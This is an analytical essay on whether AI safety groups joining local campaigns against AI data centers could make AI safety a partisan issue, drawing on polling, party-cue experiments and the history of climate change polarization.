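# Would alliances against data centers turn AI safety into a partisan issue like climate change?

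## The worry about joining data center opponents, and the four claims behind it

A data center is a building full of computers that store files and run programs for people elsewhere. Most of the ones now in dispute are large sites where companies train artificial intelligence models and run them for customers. Their clusters of high-performance chips use far more electricity and land than ordinary data centers do (Tran, *How AI Data Centers Are Shaping Politics*, 2026). In Virginia, which has the world's highest concentration of data centers, they use 26 percent of the state's electricity, compared with 4 percent nationally. Serving them requires new power plants and transmission lines, and ratepayers, the households and businesses that pay electricity bills, often cover part of the cost.

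Many people who live near proposed data centers oppose them. According to Grist's *America's data center backlash is bipartisan* (2026), more than 800 groups in 49 states were fighting about 1,500 planned data centers by June 2026, and in the first three months of that year opponents stalled or blocked at least 75 projects worth roughly $130 billion. Opponents often demand a moratorium, a temporary legal halt to approving or building data centers.

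A much smaller group of people worries about what the AI running in data centers might one day do. AI safety is the effort to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, including harm from misuse and loss of human control. Andy Masley, a blogger known for writing about AI's environmental impact, gives a fair list of the fears behind it. People could turn AI into a weapon, or a few people could use it to establish a permanent dictatorship. Automated processes that nobody can follow could gradually take control of society. AI systems could also develop their own goals and override human ones.

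Advocates disagree about the remedy. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called on AI laboratories to pause training their most advanced systems for at least six months, in a letter that drew more than 30,000 signatures, Energy Daily reports. California state senator Scott Wiener proposed an AI safety bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Others want a treaty banning superintelligence, AI that would far exceed human abilities. These proposals have little to do with wells, farmland or electricity bills, but some AI safety supporters now want to join the campaigns against data centers. Others think joining would make AI safety a left-wing cause and lose it conservative votes it needs.

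### Why people worried about software turn to buildings

For people who want to build a mass movement about AI, part of the appeal of joining data center opponents is how many people they can turn out. About 200 people came to the "Stop the AI Race" protest in San Francisco on March 21, 2026, the largest AI safety protest in US history up to then, according to Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*. Earlier ones had drawn closer to 25. Six months before, hundreds of people had come to a planning commission meeting about a single data center in Howell Township, Michigan, which has around 8,000 residents. "Normally we have like three people," the commission's vice chair told them. The meeting ran past two in the morning.

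The other part is access. The Week's *Will the data center backlash halt AI's advance?* points out that an ordinary citizen cannot stop Anthropic from distributing Claude but can object to a new building at a city council meeting. Data centers are also the one piece of the AI industry that people can see. Battelle Media's *The Data Center Debate Rages. Will It Change the Course of History?* (2026) says they "give the monster a body", and Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) treats them as a proxy through which people judge AI itself. Schneier on Security's *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (2026) is more skeptical, suggesting that AI companies may be content for the anger to focus on data centers because they can tolerate losing a good share of their proposals.

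*Why not take the AI fight to the ground*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where people concerned about AI debate strategy, describes what an alliance might look like in practice. The writer did not think a data center moratorium was good policy, but could tolerate parts of one in exchange for a stake in the result. The writer imagined asking a relative on a county commission to slip a clause into a data center ban, forbidding AI companies to ship untested models to the county. The clause might well fail in court, but the writer did not mind, because people would at least start asking what an "untested model" is. A commenter objected that opponents of data centers are a somewhat distinct group from opponents of AI and care mostly about local effects.

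Another argument for an alliance comes from desperation. In *AI populism's safety problem*, Hashim considers it naive to count on strong, expert-designed regulation in the current political climate, so a populist wave may be the only way to get the gravest risks considered at all. Hashim adds that the foundations of any such coalition look shaky so far.

### The worry in its clearest form

In March 2026 Bernie Sanders, the left-wing independent senator from Vermont, announced that he would seek a national moratorium on new data centers. Before he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez unveiled the bill on March 25, a LessWrong user responded with a post titled *Sanders's data center moratorium is risky strategy for AI*. The writer shared Sanders's concerns, including that humans could lose control of superintelligent AI, and credited him with putting them at the center of his announcement.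 But the writer thought the plan was a mistake, partly because it would do little to slow AI and, more importantly, because it could set back the political movement that might slow it.

The writer expects calls for a data center moratorium to provoke a backlash against AI regulation. Much of the existing opposition to data centers comes from complaints about water and energy, which the writer considers partisan and factually weak. Whatever Sanders intends, the public therefore hears the moratorium as another such complaint rather than a proposal about existential risk. Opponents of AI regulation will then cite it as proof that all such regulation is "just left-wing populist environmentalism dressed up in safety language", and anyone proposing serious controls on computing power will first have to overcome that association. The writer would prefer a nonpartisan coalition that talks to legislators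 about engineered bioweapons and nuclear deterrence, and works toward a verified international ban on superintelligence.

The post contains little evidence for this forecast. It cites only the top YouTube comment under Sanders's video and the precedent of the "tech right", the technology figures who turned against progressives around 2024. The writer sees their influence in the AI policy of David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump. The writer also allows for a better outcome, in which the bill fails to pass but makes the idea of a pause respectable without polarizing anyone.

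Sanders's bill, which opens with expert warnings of catastrophe from unchecked AI, did draw something like the predicted attack. In *The Sanders-AOC Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Add Up*, a statement for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, Omaar accused the bill's sponsors of settling on a moratorium first and then casting "a net of disparate fears" to build support, and singled out the safety reasoning as the clearest example. But this was a charge of opportunism, not quite the charge of disguised environmentalism that the LessWrong writer expected, and a critic like Omaar might have opposed the bill however Sanders had worded it.

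Others have the same fear without any particular bill in mind. In *The current AI strategic landscape*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a veteran campaigner for economic equality and lower emissions sees AI following the pattern of climate change, with the public and the experts on one side and corporations and government on the other. The campaigner writes that such a fight is "AT BEST slow going" and that there may not be enough time for it with AI. Phil Hazelden, a programmer who believes AI could wipe out humanity, attended a British protest in February 2026 that the safety group Pause AI had organized jointly with a left-leaning group, Pull the Plug. Understanding AI reports that Hazelden came away feeling it had been "a sort of generic lefty anti-big-tech thing" and not something to support.

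### The opposing case

The obvious reply is that opponents of data centers are not all on the left. *In a divided America, the left and right unite* (Weissert and Bryan, 2026) describes a meeting in Murdock, Nebraska (population around 275), where conservative farmers and the state chapter of the Sierra Club, an environmental group, were on one side and labor leaders were on the other. The surrounding county had recently approved a 12-month moratorium. In Indiana, another Republican state, the anger is about money. The head of a consumer group there told Fortune (2025) that ratepayers would still cover nearly 40 percent of the costs under a law meant to make data centers pay most of them.

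The New Republic's *What Bernie and AOC Get Wrong About Data Centers*, written by a resident of a rural North Carolina county, gives a reason to think this is more than coincidence. It argues that conservatives at zoning hearings are expressing an older conviction rather than borrowing progressive language. They believe outside capital has no right to impose irreversible changes on a community without the community's consent. People can share that conviction while disagreeing about climate and labor policy. If so, an AI safety group that joins them has joined a movement about consent, and it can choose conservative partners. For example, the conservative organization Humans First was planning protests against data centers in at least 13 places in June 2026, according to Axios' *Conservatives plan nationwide protest against AI data centers* (2026).

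The same New Republic essay supports a moratorium but warns that the Sanders bill, with its talk of redistribution and climate justice, could make the movement feel to rural conservatives "like someone else's cause". Enthusiasm on the left could have the same effect. *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* (2026), in the socialist magazine Jacobin, welcomes the local revolts as the working-class coalition that many on the left have always dreamed of. The LessWrong post raises a different worry, that a data center bill would put conservatives off AI safety. Both worries could be right, but the LessWrong post concerns one senator's bill, so it doesn't show that working with Nebraska farmers carries the same risk.

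### Coding, gaps and cues

The partisan gap is the difference, in percentage points, between the shares of Democrats and Republicans who hold a view. Gallup found that 75 percent of Democrats and 63 percent of Republicans oppose building AI data centers in their own area, a gap of 12 points. Party coding is the public's habit of seeing a position as belonging to one party, or to the left or right. Party coding may not match the partisan gap. For example, Republicans who oppose local data centers could keep opposing them while coming to see the organized campaign as Democratic.

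A party cue is a signal from a party's leaders or allied media about which side its supporters should take. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70 percent of Democrats and 64 percent of Republicans want a law requiring companies to test advanced AI models for dangers before release. Then a Republican president calls the law a green plot against data centers, allied broadcasters repeat the claim, and a month later the figures are 72 and 48 percent. The gap between the parties has grown from 6 points to 24. If the parties are equally large, overall support has only slipped from 67 to 60 percent, still a comfortable majority. But Republican members of Congress can no longer count on most of their party's voters to support the law.

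### Four claims

Stated in full, the worry about an alliance is a chain of four claims:

1. Opposition to data centers is becoming left-coded.
2. That coding carries over to AI safety.
3. An alliance adds to the carry-over, beyond what would happen anyway.
4. The coding would make AI safety laws harder to pass.

The worry, at least in this form, requires all four claims to be true. Someone who gives each claim a 70 percent chance, assuming the ones before it hold, should give all four together about a 24 percent chance (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). That may still be too high a risk for something this important, but it is much lower than the confidence people often express when they raise the worry.

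If opposition to data centers stays politically mixed, an alliance has no left-wing label to pass on to AI safety, and could even help by associating it with a cause that farmers and environmentalists share. An AI safety group could still pick up a left-wing label directly from its partners, as Hazelden felt had happened in Britain, but it could avoid that by choosing other partners. A single poll showing majorities in both parties cannot establish whether opposition is staying mixed. That requires repeating the same poll question with both parties over time, and looking at local votes in Republican and Democratic areas and the positions that party leaders take. Megan Mullin, a political scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, told Grist that once issues that unite people across party lines attract broad political attention, "the forces of partisanship tend to overwhelm everything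 else". Data centers now have that attention, and several prominent Democrats campaigned on restricting them before their party won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, as Edwards reports in *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown* (2026).

The fight over data centers could become strongly associated with the left without harming AI safety if voters kept the two subjects apart. They might, since some critics of the industry dismiss talk of existential risk as hype, and the labor journalist Brian Merchant told Understanding AI that Sanders's remarks about it had alienated some people on the labor left. Surveys that ask the same people about both subjects can show whether their opinions are correlated, but not whether one influences the other. An experiment could come closer by showing a random half of a sample a left-wing politician's case against data centers, showing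 the rest something unrelated, and then asking everyone about a law on AI testing. If Republicans in the first group like the law less than Republicans in the second, the association with the left has spread to AI safety.

The effect of the alliance itself is the hardest thing to establish, because it depends on a comparison with a world in which AI safety groups stayed away. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Sanders announced legislation in September 2026 to ban superintelligence permanently. That is a core AI safety demand, and it would look left-wing even without the data center fight, because Sanders is one of the best-known figures on the American left. In the invented example above, Republican support for the testing law fell by 16 points. If it would have fallen by 13 without any alliance, then staying away could have prevented only 3 points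 of the drop. Researchers can't observe the real figure directly. They can only approximate it by comparing organizations that took up data centers with similar ones that did not, or countries where the fight took different courses.

Finally, a partisan gap matters here only if it stops laws, and it may not. A party can pass bills its opponents dislike when it controls enough of the government, and a frightening demand from the left can make a modest one look attractive. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs the pro-safeguards group Public First Action, hinted at the second possibility when he told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that if the White House's limited regulations fall through, "plan B is Bernie at the moment". The relevant evidence is how bills with wide partisan gaps have fared compared with bills without them, who held power at the time, and whether the laws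 survived a change of government.

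## Theory and experiments on how issues become partisan

Political scientists have a fairly standard account of how disagreement over an issue within each party becomes disagreement between the parties. Leaders take visible, opposing positions, allied media repeat them, and voters gradually adopt their own party's position, often without having thought much about the issue. If that account is right, opposition to data centers could become partisan even if it seems to come from both parties today.

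### Leaders first, voters later

*Issue Evolution* (1989), by Edward Carmines and James Stimson, traces the classic case of an issue becoming partisan, the split between the American parties over civil rights. In the 1950s a voter who cared about civil rights had little reason to prefer either party, because Republicans in Congress were at least as supportive as Democrats, whose southern wing defended segregation. The 1958 elections then brought a group of liberal northern Democrats into the Senate. The difference between the parties became clear in 1964, because the Democratic president, Lyndon Johnson, signed the Civil Rights Act and his Republican opponent, Barry Goldwater, had voted against it. Party activists then sorted themselves between the parties by their views on civil rights. Ordinary voters noticed that the parties now differed, and over the following years their views and party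 loyalties aligned.

Carmines and Stimson thought issues rarely become partisan, because most never split party leaders or are too technical for voters to react to. The ones that do tend to be "easy" issues, which people can judge by gut feeling. A huge data center next to a farm is an easy issue, while a law on testing AI models is a hard one. So data centers could become partisan sooner than AI safety would on its own, and an alliance would tie AI safety to them.

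John Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) models how voters form opinions from political messages. In Zaller's model, people who follow the news more closely receive more of these messages. They reject a message mainly when they can tell that it clashes with their values or comes from the other side. They answer polls by averaging whatever considerations come to mind. If leaders of both parties agree, attentive Democrats and Republicans both move toward the shared position. If leaders disagree, each group accepts its own side's messages and rejects the other's, so the most attentive people move furthest apart. Zaller's main example was the Vietnam War, which attentive liberals and conservatives both supported until prominent liberals turned against it.

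Megan Mullin gave a short version of this theory when she said that partisanship overwhelms cross-party issues once they attract broad political attention. Grist raises the possibility that the data center backlash is in its "pre-partisan phase". A Republican in Indiana who is angry about her electricity bill currently rarely hears Republican leaders say that her complaint is a Democratic one. If she heard this every week, under Zaller's model she would slowly collect reasons to discount her complaint.

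In this theory, politicians and media that voters recognize as their own play the leading role in making an issue partisan, and a small AI safety group allied with data center opponents at a county hearing is neither. The group could still affect the outcome indirectly, by persuading a famous politician to take up the cause or by giving an opponent something to attack. But if leaders are going to split over data centers anyway, the group's presence at the hearing should make little difference to how voters see the issue.

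### When the party's name outweighs the policy

The best-known experiment on party cues is in Cohen's *Party Over Policy* (2003). Cohen recruited college students with strong views, 48 liberals and 31 conservatives, and had them read what looked like a newspaper report on a proposed welfare program. In one version the program was more generous than any in the country, with almost $800 a month for a family with one child, full medical insurance and a guaranteed job at the end. In the other it paid $250 a month and ended benefits after a year and a half. Independently of the version, half the students read that 95 percent of House Democrats but only 10 percent of House Republicans supported the program, and the other half read the reverse.

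The students then rated the program from 1 (extremely opposed) to 7 (extremely in favor). Liberals gave it an average of 5.46 when Democrats supported it and 3.15 when Democrats opposed it. Conservatives gave it an average of 5.49 with Republican support and 2.69 without it. Whether the program was lavish or harsh had no detectable effect on the difference between the two groups.

In a second study, of 54 liberals, students who saw no mention of party rated the generous program 4.75 and the harsh one 3.31. But those told that Democrats backed the harsh program rated it 5.00, while those told that Republicans backed the generous one rated it 3.20. Students who knew more about welfare followed their party just as much. Yet students rated their party's position as one of the least important influences on their opinion.

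The participants were small groups of committed young partisans responding to an invented program. Cohen expected weaker effects on issues such as abortion, where people already know what each position means morally. AI regulation is much more like the welfare program. Few voters have a settled view of what a "frontier model" is or who should test one, so they could easily rely on party labels to interpret a proposal.

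Donald Trump made a more natural test possible because he had taken both liberal and conservative positions on many of the same issues. Barber and Pope (2018), in *Does Party Trump Ideology*, told some survey respondents about a liberal position Trump had taken and others about a conservative one. Strong Republicans, people who approved of Trump, self-described conservatives and people who knew little about politics were the most likely to follow him in either direction. The result for the last group fits the common picture of uninformed voters following their leaders. It is also compatible with Zaller's view that the least informed often never hear the message, because the survey delivered it to everyone.

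In *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking*, Barber and Pope (2023) later tested whether people resist cues on issues they care about. Before the 2018 midterm elections, they asked 978 people how much they cared about each of 20 issues. After the election, they asked for positions on the same issues, sometimes telling people Trump's position. They scored support for the liberal position as 1, opposition as −1 and "don't know" as 0. Hearing that Trump took the liberal side moved Republicans toward that side by 0.32 if they did not care about the issue at all and by 0.22 if they cared very much. Even the smaller shift is equivalent to 11 in every 100 Republicans switching from opposition to support, since each switch changes a person's score by 2.

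When Trump took the conservative side, Republicans who cared very much about the issue moved by 0.18 in his direction, and those who did not care at all moved by only 0.06. The margins of error overlap in both comparisons, so the role of caring is less certain than the effect of the cue itself. Still, a Republican president who told supporters to welcome data centers would be giving a conventional pro-business cue, and Barber and Pope's results give little reason to expect Republicans to ignore it merely because they care about the subject.

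The distance between the parties may matter as well. James Druckman, Erik Peterson and Rune Slothuus tested this in *How Elite Partisan Polarization Affects Public Opinion Formation* (2013), with experiments on oil drilling and immigration. Participants read strong or weak arguments on each side. Some also learned which party backed each side and read that the parties were either far apart and united or close together and internally divided. Participants who weren't told the parties' positions, or who read that the parties were close together, tended to favor the side with the stronger argument. Those who read that the parties were far apart followed their own party even when its argument was weak, and felt more confident in their opinions. Opposition to data centers still divides both parties internally, so these results suggest that now is a better time to make arguments than after each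 party has united.

### Green labels and unwelcome remedies

The LessWrong worry about Sanders was specifically that conservatives would see AI safety as environmentalism in disguise. Fuqua School of Business' *Environmental Labels May Discourage Conservatives from Buying Energy-Efficient Products* describes a 2013 experiment in which Dena Gromet, Howard Kunreuther and Rick Larrick gave 210 people $2 to spend on a light bulb and let them keep the change. All of them learned that the efficient bulb lasted 9,000 hours longer and cut energy costs by 75 percent. For some participants, the efficient bulb cost $1.50 and the ordinary one 50 cents. Liberals and conservatives bought the efficient bulb at about the same high rate when its sticker was blank, but moderates and conservatives bought it less often when the sticker said "Protect The Environment".

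The result is neat because only the sticker changed, but it is easy to overstate. Scientific American's *Political ideology can dominate other factors in choosing energy efficiency* quotes the finding that most people of every ideology still chose the more expensive efficient bulb. When both bulbs cost 50 cents, all but one participant bought the efficient one, regardless of the sticker. According to *Which Consumers Change Their Food Choices in Response to Carbon Footprint Labels*, the bulb experiment was the only one to examine how ideology affects responses to environmental labels when people make real choices.

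A survey of 657 adults by the same team suggests that conservatives were less keen on energy efficiency mainly because they cared less about reducing carbon emissions. Lower energy costs and independence from foreign oil appealed more widely. Many complaints about data centers have nothing to do with carbon. When the University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* asked people to explain their views, opponents in both parties most often used the words "water", "resources" and "environment". A Republican who talks about the environment because a well might run dry may not react to the word as the light bulb buyers did.

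The nearest thing to evidence for the carry-over claim comes from *Solution Aversion* (Campbell and Kay, 2014), which argues that people doubt a problem when they dislike the proposed remedy. In its central experiment, as described in Duke Today's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014), Democrats and Republicans read a claim that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees this century, followed by a proposed policy. When the policy was a carbon tax or another form of regulation, 22 percent of Republicans accepted that temperatures would rise at least that much, compared with 55 percent when the policy relied on the free market and green technology. Democrats' answers did not depend on the policy. In a separate experiment about violent home break-ins, supporters of gun control played down the problem when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws.

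If people respond to AI the same way, conservatives who hear about loss of control only from people demanding a moratorium might conclude that the danger is exaggerated. That would be worse than losing their support for one bill. But each experiment had only 120 to 188 participants, from both parties. If each group had 40 Republicans, for example, the margin of error on that 33-point difference would be about 20 points either way. The effect also depends on people disliking the remedy. Most Republicans oppose building data centers near them, so some may find a local ban less objectionable than a new federal agency or an international treaty, which are closer to what AI safety advocates usually want.

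Once a subject has divided people, they may interpret the same sentence differently. *The ideological divide and climate change opinion* describes a study in which 556 Americans interpreted phrases from a 2007 United Nations climate report. The report used "very likely" for probabilities above 90 percent. Participants took it to mean 62 percent on average, and the conservatives among them took it to mean about 50 percent. Warnings about AI also rely heavily on phrases like this.

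### Arguments that survive the cue

The strongest evidence against the gloomier reading is an experiment much larger than any of Cohen's, reported in *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*. In September 2021, Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023) surveyed more than 5,000 people who had voted for Trump or Joe Biden and identified with that candidate's party. Each person gave an opinion on 5 of 24 policy issues after seeing their leader's position, a message arguing against that position, both, or neither. On waterboarding, for example, some Republicans read that a Senate report had found such techniques rarely produced reliable intelligence, and some of those also learned that Trump had endorsed the techniques (Rand and Tappin, *Have we become too partisan to be swayed*, MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy).

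Tappin and colleagues found that the leader's position moved people, often more than the message did. But the message worked about as well on people who knew their leader disagreed with it as on people who didn't know. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a message raises Republican support for an AI testing law by 4 points and news of Trump's opposition lowers it by 6. The results fit a net drop of 2 points among Republicans who see both, rather than the drop of about 6 points we would expect if the news made them ignore the message.

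This conflicts with what Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus found about polarized parties. The later experiment deserves more weight on whether arguments keep working, because it covered 24 issues instead of two, and Brailey and Kelly reproduced its results in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)* and found that they held up under further checks. But the result is less comforting for AI safety advocates than it first sounds. The law in the invented example still loses support, and participants in the real experiment saw only the leader's position, without a sympathetic broadcaster explaining why the leader was right.

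Other experiments point to conditions that weaken party cues. Bolsen, Druckman and Cook, in *The Influence of Partisan Motivated Reasoning on Public Opinion*, found that party loyalty distorted people's judgment of an energy law less when some but not all politicians in each party supported it, or when people were explicitly asked to form an accurate opinion. NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026) reports newer work by Ryan McKay and a colleague in which clear information about a policy reduced the influence of party cues, but encouraging people to think harder made no measurable difference. *Updating amidst Disagreement* adds that partisans who know their own party's view still take the other party's view into account. An AI safety group could apply the first finding by recruiting a few sponsors from each party before either party's leadership takes a side.

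Who delivers a message can matter too. Afrouzi, Arteaga and Weisburst (2023) had people listen to Barack Obama and Trump each speak for and against immigration, and compared the effect with that of an actor reading the same speeches. The presidents had more effect than the actor when they told their own party's supporters something unexpected. Cohen had happened to find something similar: students liked a program better when it ran against its backers' usual ideology. This is an argument for the approach of Humans First, which put a conservative messenger in front of conservatives.

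In October 2021 researchers tested an unexpected messenger outside a survey by spending $100,000 to show millions of American YouTube users a 27-second video of Trump's comments about the COVID-19 vaccine. *Counter-stereotypical messaging and partisan cues* (2023) estimates that the ads led to 103 more vaccines in the average county where they ran, or about 104,000 in total. That would be only about a dollar per vaccine. But if the ads had done nothing, chance would have produced an apparent gain that large almost 10 percent of the time, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

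### Experiments on data centers and AI

Researchers have begun to run experiments on data centers, but mostly to learn what would make people accept them. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* randomly assigned more than 3,200 adults to four groups to test which kinds of investment by tech companies the public would prefer in return for a data center. It asked for their opinions before and after, which makes small changes easier to detect. It did not vary the party or politician behind the offers.

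Polls by advocacy groups come closer to testing framing, but they don't isolate its effect. Climate Power's *AI Data Center Research Brief Deck* (2026) reports a February 2026 poll in which opponents of building data centers powered by fossil fuels outnumbered supporters by 16 percentage points, while supporters led by 25 points when the data centers were powered by clean energy. Because the power source itself changed between the questions, this 41-point swing provides little evidence about the effect of labels.

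The Rainey Center, a policy group, asked voters about what it described as President Trump's "Ratepayer Protection Pledge", under which tech companies would build their own power plants for data centers. Support was 65 percent among Republicans and 46 percent among Democrats. Trump's name may explain much of the difference, since the idea of making big companies pay for their own power is unlikely to appeal only to Republicans. Establishing that would require a comparison with people who read about the same pledge without his name. The Rainey Center also argues that Republicans view data centers more favorably when they hear about competition with China. That claim should be tested in the same way, by comparing them with Republicans who don't hear about it.

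In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, then guessed how Democrats and Republicans would rate it. They answered again after a conversation with an AI system. Challenging what people expected of the parties reduced polarization. Asking for these guesses would help here because they measure party coding (which party people associate with a view) separately from the partisan gap (how far Democrats and Republicans actually differ).

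No experiment appears to have tested whether alliances against data centers make AI safety partisan. A direct test would describe the same AI testing law to several random groups of Republicans. One group would read that an AI safety organization supports the law. Another would also read that the organization campaigns against data centers alongside environmentalists, and a third that it does so alongside conservative farmers. The difference in support between the first two groups would estimate the alliance's immediate effect, and the third group would show whether a different partner avoids any loss of support. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 3-point drop, as in the earlier invented example, researchers would need more than 4,000 Republicans in each group, compared with 79 participants in Cohen's first study.

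### From a few minutes to several years

These experiments randomly assign who sees a cue, so they can isolate its effect more easily than polls taken over several years can. But most of the experiments last only minutes, and issues like civil rights took years to divide the parties.

In *Estimating the Persistence of Party Cue Influence in a Panel Survey Experiment*, Tappin and Hewitt measured how quickly the effect of a party cue fades. In January 2021 they showed people Trump's and Obama's opposing positions on some of five issues, including single-payer healthcare and foreign aid. The cue moved opinions by about half a point on a seven-point scale. Three days later, about half of that effect remained among the 773 people who completed both surveys. The remaining effect was no weaker among people who had not stated an opinion in the first survey, so participants were not just repeating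 an answer they remembered. Tappin and Hewitt had picked issues on which earlier research had found at least moderate cue effects, so half a point is probably a high estimate for issues in general.

Two measurements are not enough to predict how the effect would change over time. If it kept halving every three days, only about 3 percent would be left after 15 days. But it might level off. Tappin and Hewitt cite experiments with newspaper opinion pieces in which about half the initial change remained up to a month later. Hearing a cue every evening for two years, rather than once, could also make the real effect much larger than any measured in a survey, though counterarguments, boredom and a visible construction site could make it smaller.

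Evidence from actual policy changes suggests that party cues also work outside surveys. Nemčok, Wass and Vesa, in *Partisan Influence on Policy Preferences in Retrenching the Welfare State*, studied two welfare reforms in Finland and found that voters' preferences shifted in response to reforms their own party had introduced. Unlike Cohen's students, Finnish voters knew that the reforms were real and might affect them.

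Survey experiments also fix the leader's position in advance, while real politicians can change theirs when voters get angry. Grist reports that Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas and a firm Trump supporter, urged state lawmakers in June 2026 to regulate data centers aggressively. If he was responding to his voters, the public was influencing a party leader, whereas these experiments measure how leaders influence the public.

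## What happened to climate change, fracking and the Keystone XL pipeline

In the 1990s Republicans and Democrats held similar views on climate change. Later, New Yorkers from both parties fought fracking, and Nebraska ranchers who usually voted Republican joined environmentalists against the Keystone XL oil pipeline. All three issues eventually divided the parties nationally. People who worry about data centers cite such cases because the bipartisan agreement ended, so we can't use them to estimate how often that happens. But for each case we can ask who changed position first, how long the split took and whether an alliance caused it.

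### Climate change: from no gap to 54 points

In 1997, 47 percent of Republicans and 46 percent of Democrats said the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008 the figures were 41 and 76 percent, the sociologist Dunlap reported in *Partisan Gap on Global Warming Grows* (2008). In March 2026 they were 28 and 82 percent, according to Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* The table tracks two questions from the same polling series.

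| Question | Year | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effects have already begun | 1997 | 46% | 47% | −1 |
| | 2001 | 60% | 49% | 11 |
| | 2008 | 76% | 41% | 35 |
| | 2010 | 70% | 29% | 41 |
| | 2026 | 82% | 28% | 54 |
| Human pollution is the main cause | 2001 | 72% | 52% | 20 |
| | 2008 | 73% | 42% | 31 |
| | 2026 | 90% | 28% | 62 |

Democrats and Republicans are just as far apart on policy. Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026) reports a Pew Research Center poll in which 87 percent of Democrats and 31 percent of Republicans wanted the federal government to do more about climate change. The gap has never been below 51 points in the decade that Pew has asked the question.

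Between 1997 and 2008, the share of Democrats who said the effects of climate change had already begun rose by 30 points, while the Republican share fell by only 6. The Republican share then fell another 12 points over the next two years. During that time, Barack Obama became president and the House passed a Democratic bill to cap carbon emissions, but there was also a deep recession, which may have made people less willing to worry about the climate.

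In 2008, Dunlap wondered whether John McCain, the Republican presidential candidate, would change Republican voters' views on climate change, since he supported limits on emissions. The 2010 figure suggests that one sympathetic leader, or at least one who had just lost an election, was not enough to change them.

### The autumn of 1997

Researchers measured an early part of the split as it happened. In the autumn of 1997, President Bill Clinton and Vice President Al Gore campaigned for the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to cut greenhouse gas emissions, while many prominent Republicans expressed doubts about global warming. For *The impact of the fall 1997 debate about global warming*, Krosnick, Holbrook and Visser (2000) surveyed 688 adults just before the campaign opened with a White House conference on October 6. They put the same questions to another 725 adults after the treaty talks ended.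 They also counted television news stories about global warming, and found 12 from July to September and 224 from October to December.

Overall opinion barely changed. Before the debate, 77 percent of people thought the world had probably been warming, and afterward 79 percent did. But the share rose from 73 to 87 percent among strong Democrats and only from 68 to 69 percent among strong Republicans, so the gap between them grew from 5 points to 18. On whether temperatures would rise in the future, Republicans moved instead, from 66 down to 55 percent. The national totals alone would have suggested that the debate had little effect. Likewise, a steady 70 percent opposed to data centers could conceal rising opposition in one party and falling opposition in the other.

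These figures are less certain than they appear, though. Strong partisans made up roughly 30 percent of Americans in surveys of that period. If the same was true of this sample, the 13-point increase in the gap has a margin of error of about 17 points, so it could be due to chance. The gap did widen on all four questions for which Krosnick and his colleagues gave results by party, including whether the government should limit air pollution by businesses (from 4 points to 14). That makes chance a less likely explanation, but the same people answered all four questions, so the results are weaker evidence than four separate surveys would be.

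*American Opinion on Global Warming*, an article by the same researchers in the magazine *Resources*, adds that views changed most among people who said they knew little about global warming. In that group, the gap between strong Democrats and strong Republicans on past warming grew from 1 point to 20. Among people who said they knew more, it grew from 9 to 11. This fits poorly with Zaller's model, in which the most attentive people move furthest apart when leaders disagree.

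The model fits better over longer periods. *A Cooling Climate for Change?* (Guber 2013) compared Gallup polls from 1990, 2000 and 2010 and found that people divided by party only as they acquired information and learned where leaders stood. *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)* (Tesler 2017) found that how closely conservatives followed the news was perhaps the strongest predictor of their doubts about climate change but was unrelated to their doubts about evolution. Conservatives seem to have learned to doubt global warming from politics, whereas they can learn to doubt evolution at church.

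### Industry money or Democratic leaders?

Opponents of climate policy organized well before the public split along party lines. George H. W. Bush's administration opposed a climate treaty in 1989. *Defeating Kyoto* (McCright and Dunlap, 2003) describes how conservative think tanks mobilized between 1990 and 1997 to dispute the science, often working with a small group of skeptical scientists who had ties to the fossil fuel industry. After Republicans won Congress in 1994, those scientists appeared more often at congressional hearings and in major newspapers.

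In July 1997, the Senate voted 95–0 to reject in advance any treaty that required emissions cuts from the United States but not from developing countries, or that would seriously harm the American economy. Senators of both parties therefore opposed the kind of treaty that Clinton began promoting months later, at a time when most voters in both parties believed the world was warming.

Dunlap and McCright write in *The Climate Change Denial Campaign* that the fossil fuel industry started the campaign against climate science, and that much of corporate America and the conservative movement soon joined it. One of the main groups was the Global Climate Coalition, which companies and trade associations funded. Grist reports that it ran on between $500,000 and $2 million a year, but DeSmog's *Global Climate Coalition (GCC)* cites a Los Angeles Times figure of more than $13 million for the coalition's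 advertisements against the Kyoto treaty in 1997. The coalition's 1995 communications plan, quoted in testimony to the Senate Budget Committee, emphasized scientific uncertainty, lost jobs, higher energy costs and the surrender of American sovereignty to an international bureaucracy.

The political scientists Merkley and Stecula (2020) think this account leaves out an important influence on Republican voters. In *Party Cues in the News*, they argue that these voters were largely reacting against prominent Democrats who called for action. They combined nearly 200 polls from 1986 to 2014 into a measure of climate skepticism and compared it with an automated analysis of news coverage. Skepticism rose and fell with party leaders' messages, especially those from Democrats.

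A correlation like this could have other causes. Democrats talk about the climate most when they are trying to pass a bill, which is also when industry has the most reason to advertise against it. Merkley and Stecula therefore also tested party cues in an experiment on 3,000 Americans, and they present the results as further evidence that the cues cause the skepticism. But such an experiment can't show how much of the change since the 1990s came from Democratic leaders.

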